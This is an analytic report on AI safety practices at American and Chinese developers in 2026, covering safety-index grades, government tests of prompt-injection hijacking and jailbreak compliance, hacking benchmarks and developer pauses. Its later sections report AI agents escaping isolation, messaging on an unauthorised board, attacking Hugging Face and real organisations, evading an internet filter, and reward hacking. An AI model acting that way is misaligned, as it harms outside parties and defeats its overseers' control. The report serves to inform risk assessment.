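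The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the July 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas. The indicators include whether a company tests its models for dangerous abilities, how the models score on public safety tests, and whether employees can safely report problems. Seven outside experts gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew best. They graded against fixed standards but decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the letters into numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averaged them within each area and then across the six. The experts included Zeng Yi from Beijing and Robert Trager, who co-wrote several of the race models.

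| Company | Overall grade | Previous grade | Risk assessment | Current harms | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C+ | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D | D+ | D- | D+ |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | D- (0.88) | D | F | C- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | F | C- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | D- | F | D |
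| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D | F | D- | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | None | F | F | D- |

The American companies averaged 1.78 and the Chinese companies 0.74, a gap of about one full grade. The gap between Anthropic and xAI, both American, is nearly twice as large. One careless developer with a capable model is enough to cause a catastrophe, so each country's worst grade may matter more than its average. The two countries are close on that measure, since xAI scored only slightly higher than DeepSeek. The index also leaves out Moonshot, which released one of China's strongest models in mid-July.

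### Documents and behaviour

Most of the evidence comes from what companies choose to publish. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims, and that it is hard to tell whether a company that publishes little about safety is also doing little. It also surveyed the companies, and whether a company responded is one of the indicators. The four companies with the best grades and Zhipu responded, while Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral did not.

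Several other indicators reflect Western disclosure practices. Companies get credit for signing a European Union code of practice and for reporting to a G7 scheme, though China is not a G7 member. To compensate, the institute gave its reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation in each area. The reviewers were not much impressed and objected that deferring to the government amounts to "complete passivity" as a strategy for highly advanced AI. The criticism is fair, since Chinese regulators have no test for loss of control.

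Disclosure seems to explain part of the gap. On current harms, which depends heavily on how models behave in public tests, Zhipu and Alibaba got a C-, one step below OpenAI and Google DeepMind and three steps above Meta. On risk assessment, which depends on what companies reveal about their own testing, both got an F. The Chinese companies' silence is still weak evidence that they don't check whether their models could help make a pathogen, because a developer that had checked and found that its model couldn't would have good reason to publish the result.

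The leading American companies also did poorly on existential safety, where no company scored above a D+. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause on their own if a model became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic risk. That might explain why grades were low overall, but it would not explain why DeepSeek's grade is so much lower than Anthropic's.

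### Tests of DeepSeek's models

Testing the models avoids relying on what developers disclose. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models, compared three DeepSeek models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic.

One test measured how easily an attacker could hijack an agent through prompt injection, which a Chinese agency later warned OpenClaw users about. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. When testers used a common jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's refusals, R1-0528 responded to 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the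 American models.

The hijacking result, which Remler cites, is less precise than it sounds. A ratio of 12 could mean 60 percent against 5 percent, or 6 percent against half a percent, and the first would be much more alarming. CAISI's announcement was also openly political, quoting Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates". But politics is unlikely to account for a difference as large as 94 to 8.

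A jailbreak helps someone who already wants to do harm. Hijacking makes an honest user's agent act against that user, which is closer to the accidents that Drexel and Kelley worry about.

DeepSeek has released stronger models since then. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested one of them, V4-Pro, for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). The model occasionally refused a hacking task, and the testers got past those refusals with little effort. This test was narrower than CAISI's, but it gives no sign that DeepSeek had fixed the problem.

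### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. Britain's AISI and America's CAISI jointly tested the model's hacking abilities after its release and published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July.

The two main tests were ExploitBench and "The Last Ones". ExploitBench has 41 tasks, each built around a real flaw in software that runs inside Google's Chrome browser. The model has to turn the flaw into a working attack, which at worst lets the attacker run any code on the victim's machine. "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The American average for ExploitBench in the table comes from *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

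| Test | Kimi K3 | Zhipu's GLM-5.2 | Most capable American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% on average |
| Tasks where the model could run any code | 0 of 41 | Not given | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average steps completed in the network attack | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete network attacks | 1 of 10 | Not given | 6 or 7 of 10 for the best two |

Kimi K3 is clearly behind. The comparison understates its danger in one respect, but it also overstates the model's ability, because the simulated network has no defenders or alarms. Completing one attack in ten shows only that the model can break into small, poorly protected systems when somebody tells it to and gives it a way in. In late 2025, researchers from Shanghai AI Laboratory and two other Chinese institutions found that none of seven frontier models could get past real defences such as web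 application firewalls, according to AI Safety in China.

The scores may understate the danger from Kimi K3 because the testers switched off the protective systems around the American models to measure their full ability. A criminal using the public American models would have to get past those systems, but Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks during the tests. A criminal may therefore get more help from the Chinese model than from a stronger American one.

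### Four to seven months

UK AISI measures how far open models trail closed ones by finding the closed model that performed about as well and counting the months between the two releases. In July 2026 it applied this method to two Chinese models, DeepSeek's V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, which was then the most capable open model for hacking.

On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best models released four months earlier. On the simulated networks, it matched a model nearly seven months older. V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks and further behind on the networks. The institute estimates an overall lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. It considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks.

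The lag could grow again. In April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had measured, and the July estimate doesn't predict when an open model will match them. Lawfare puts Kimi K3 about six months behind and attributes the figure to the joint evaluation, but the published evaluation doesn't give a lag in months.

None of these estimates covers biology or loss of control, and a country's lag can vary by field. But a lag of about half a year is too short to protect anyone for long, since even the one-year lag in the earlier hypothetical did not make up for weaker safety.

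The Chinese models are also cheaper to use. At advertised prices, an attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with either of the two Anthropic models that UK AISI used for comparison. The same amount of computing cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore try V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one attempt with either Anthropic model, which might make up for some of V4-Pro's weakness.

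### What Chinese testers found

The American and British governments have reported weak safeguards in Chinese models. CAICT, the think tank under China's industry ministry, found much the same, which makes it less likely that the two governments were simply running down a rival. ChinAI (2026), a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, describes CAICT's July 2025 tests of 15 open models for writing code: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. CAICT rated two high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable".

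In one part of the tests, people without expertise got working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts, and 9.5 percent of the outputs could do harm without changes. When testers used more advanced tricks, the models rejected fewer than 40 percent of the requests. In another part, the models resisted only 53.7 percent of requests to rewrite existing code for malicious purposes.

CAICT published most of the results without naming the models, so a bank choosing one of the 15 could not tell which two were high risk. The developers and the industry ministry presumably know, which may be enough to get the flaws fixed, but the developers avoid public embarrassment. For its 2026 round, CAICT planned to issue certificates and publicise the results, but it invited companies to register their models, so a developer that expected a poor result could stay out.

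Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform tracks Chinese and American models over time and gives them a risk index in each of four areas: cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, an early summary of the results, found that the highest index rose over a year by 31 percent for cyberattacks, 38 percent for biology, 17 percent for chemistry and 50 percent for loss of control. The indices for OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low in all four areas. The cyberattack index for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax rose sharply at first and then fell.

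In May 2026 Concordia, a Beijing organisation that works closely with Chinese developers, reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety from loss of control had stagnated. By August its risk indices had risen severalfold, and several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia had launched a new version of its platform in July, so a change in method might explain some of the increase. Even so, the finding weakens the hope that better safeguards would keep up with more capable models.

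### What Chinese developers have changed

Zhipu has made the best-documented change. When it announced GLM-5.3, it warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and said it would therefore hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. Selected security companies would get access first, in controlled settings, then paying customers, then everyone. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Zhipu had deliberately trained the model to be better at finding such flaws. By Zhipu's own figures, GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one hacking test and trailed only those two on ExploitBench, where GLM-5.2 had scored 24 percent.

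These scores come from the developer and deserve some scepticism, but if they are roughly right, the gap in released models had almost closed within three months of GLM-5.2's release. The gap in unreleased models is probably wider. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) estimates that Zhipu normally releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months. It suggests that Chinese developers use the time their American rivals spend on testing to keep improving their scores. If this outsider's estimate is right, the time taken to release a model is among the most telling differences in conduct between the two countries.

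By that standard, two weeks was a real departure. On its own servers, Zhipu also uses a program to look for suspicious requests and checks the model's written reasoning. It used its models to help defenders too, and claims to have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, including some in the Linux operating system. But two weeks is a short time to repair that many flaws in software used worldwide.

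There is less evidence of changes at three other companies. In October 2026 Concordia AI's newsletter reported that Moonshot had curbed the use of Kimi for cyberattacks, that DeepSeek was working to reduce reward hacking by agents, and that ByteDance had created a new safety department. Moonshot had already published Kimi K3's weights, so it can enforce limits only on people who use its own service. ByteDance's department could be important or could be a change in name only, depending on whether it can delay a product.

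DeepSeek's work is most directly relevant to accidents. In reward hacking, a model exploits a flaw in how it is scored, for instance by tampering with a test instead of solving the problem. An agent that learns to do this may also break other rules to get a good score. Gray Swan (2026), an American security company, launched a public tracker in December that measures reward hacking across many models. The five models with the lowest rates all came from Anthropic and OpenAI and cheated between 0.7 and 9.5 percent of the time, so any Chinese models in the comparison had higher rates. Gray Swan works for AI developers but says it funds its public tests itself.

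### Agents that got out

The most serious known accidents of 2026 nevertheless happened at American companies. In July OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR, a research group that investigated afterwards, reported in August that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored, which makes this a case of reward hacking with effects outside the test.

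OpenAI did not trace the attack of 11 to 13 July to its own agents until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Hugging Face had tried to use American models to help investigate, but their safeguards prevented this, so it used GLM-5.2 instead, Axios reports.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April. One of the models published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, the Anadolu Agency reported. Anthropic then raised its estimate of the risk that its models would tamper with an organisation's systems from "very low" to "low", according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). Meta reported an escape the same summer,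 and Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

The companies then paused some of their work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) and the Associated Press describe the main pauses.

| Developer | What it paused | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Training meant to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks in August |
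| OpenAI | Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Outside hacking tests and riskier kinds of training | Several weeks |
| OpenAI | Other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | From late September, until it had confidence in new safeguards |

The Press Trust of India reported that the last pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got around an internet filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved the public release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

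These pauses cost money, and no Chinese developer is known to have done anything comparable. Zhipu's two weeks are the nearest equivalent. But the American companies acted only after their agents had attacked outsiders, and OpenAI paused most of the work only after a second round of trouble. The US government has no regular system for reviewing models, but it can sometimes stop one. In June the Commerce Department used its powers over exports to order the suspension of Fable 5 within days of its public release, according to the Future of Life Institute.

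### Why China has reported so few escapes

The closest Chinese case involves Moonshot's Kimi K3. Frontier Security, an American cybersecurity company, said in August that the model had escaped a UK AISI sandbox, a sealed-off test environment. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) reports that, unlike the American models, it did not go on to attack anyone. Neither Moonshot nor UK AISI had commented by publication, so the claim rests on Frontier Security alone.

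Chinese AI agents may have caused fewer accidents because they are less capable. An agent that typically stalls halfway through a simulated attack is less likely to reach another organisation's computers. Chinese developers are also short of processors, which would make it expensive to run 1,200 agents at once.

Chinese developers may also test less. The attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's three break-ins happened while the companies were testing how dangerous their models were. A developer that never runs such tests can't have this kind of accident, but its customers may discover the model's abilities later, with less preparation.

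Chinese developers may instead have had accidents and not disclosed them. They have to report serious network incidents to the CAC, but nobody has to tell the public. ChinAI quotes the legal scholar Zhang Linghan as saying that China doesn't require regular testing by simulated attackers and relies mainly on researchers' ethics and timely reports to the government. American companies aren't especially quick to disclose incidents either. Anthropic took more than three months to disclose its earliest case. OpenAI's case became public because the victim was free to speak. A foreign victim of a Chinese AI agent would be just as free, so an attack as large as the one on Hugging Face would probably have become public, though perhaps without being traced to a Chinese developer. A smaller accident inside China might never become public.

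Some invented numbers show how little the count of reported escapes reveals. Suppose American developers have had ten. Chinese developers run a fifth as many capable agents, and their accidents are a third as likely to become public. If they are exactly as careful with each agent as the Americans, the expected number of reported Chinese escapes is

10 × 1/5 × 1/3 ≈ 0.7.

If they are twice as careless, it is about 1.3. A single reported escape, such as Kimi K3's, fits both cases about equally well.

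Weaker agents and less testing probably explain most of the difference so far, since the known American accidents involved models that were ahead of anything China had released. If so, the difference will not last, because Zhipu's figures for GLM-5.3 suggest that Chinese agents are becoming capable of the same accidents. Companies that release models within days of finishing them would also have less time to notice warning signs.

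### After the download

When OpenAI discovered what its agents had done, it could contain them because they ran on computers it controlled. A developer can't contain a copy of its model on somebody else's computer. UK AISI points out that developers who publish a model's weights also lose the chance to repair its safeguards as people discover weaknesses.

For a model that criminals can download, the difference between refusing 6 percent of malicious requests and refusing 92 percent matters less than it seems, because they can remove the refusals either way. Resistance to hijacking still matters a great deal, because honest companies and officials who build agents on a downloaded model have no reason to remove its protection against malicious instructions, and that protection works on their machines as well as on the developer's. DeepSeek could therefore prevent many accidents by fixing the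 vulnerability to hijacking that CAISI found, though it could do little about deliberate misuse.

The delay before publication is the one protection against misuse that a user cannot remove. UK AISI regards the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to use the best closed systems to find and repair flaws before attackers can exploit them with an open model. That lag of four to seven months is not long to update systems at the world's hospitals and power companies. A staged release adds to that time, but Zhipu's added only two weeks. Zhipu acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used GLM-5.3 after publication.

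Open models help both defenders and attackers. Hugging Face needed one for defense. According to Axios, researchers at the security company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

Less equipment is also needed now. GLM-5.3 has about 750 billion parameters, roughly a quarter of Kimi K3's size, and matches or beats it on many tests, according to Interconnects. A smaller model is cheaper to run and easier to modify, so more people can do both.

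Lawfare expects both the American and Chinese governments to be unhappy when anyone can download a powerful hacking tool. For now, each developer decides alone whether to release a model, so everyone's protection depends on the least careful one. Even a two-year delay by Zhipu in releasing a dangerous model would achieve little if another company published an equally capable one in the meantime.
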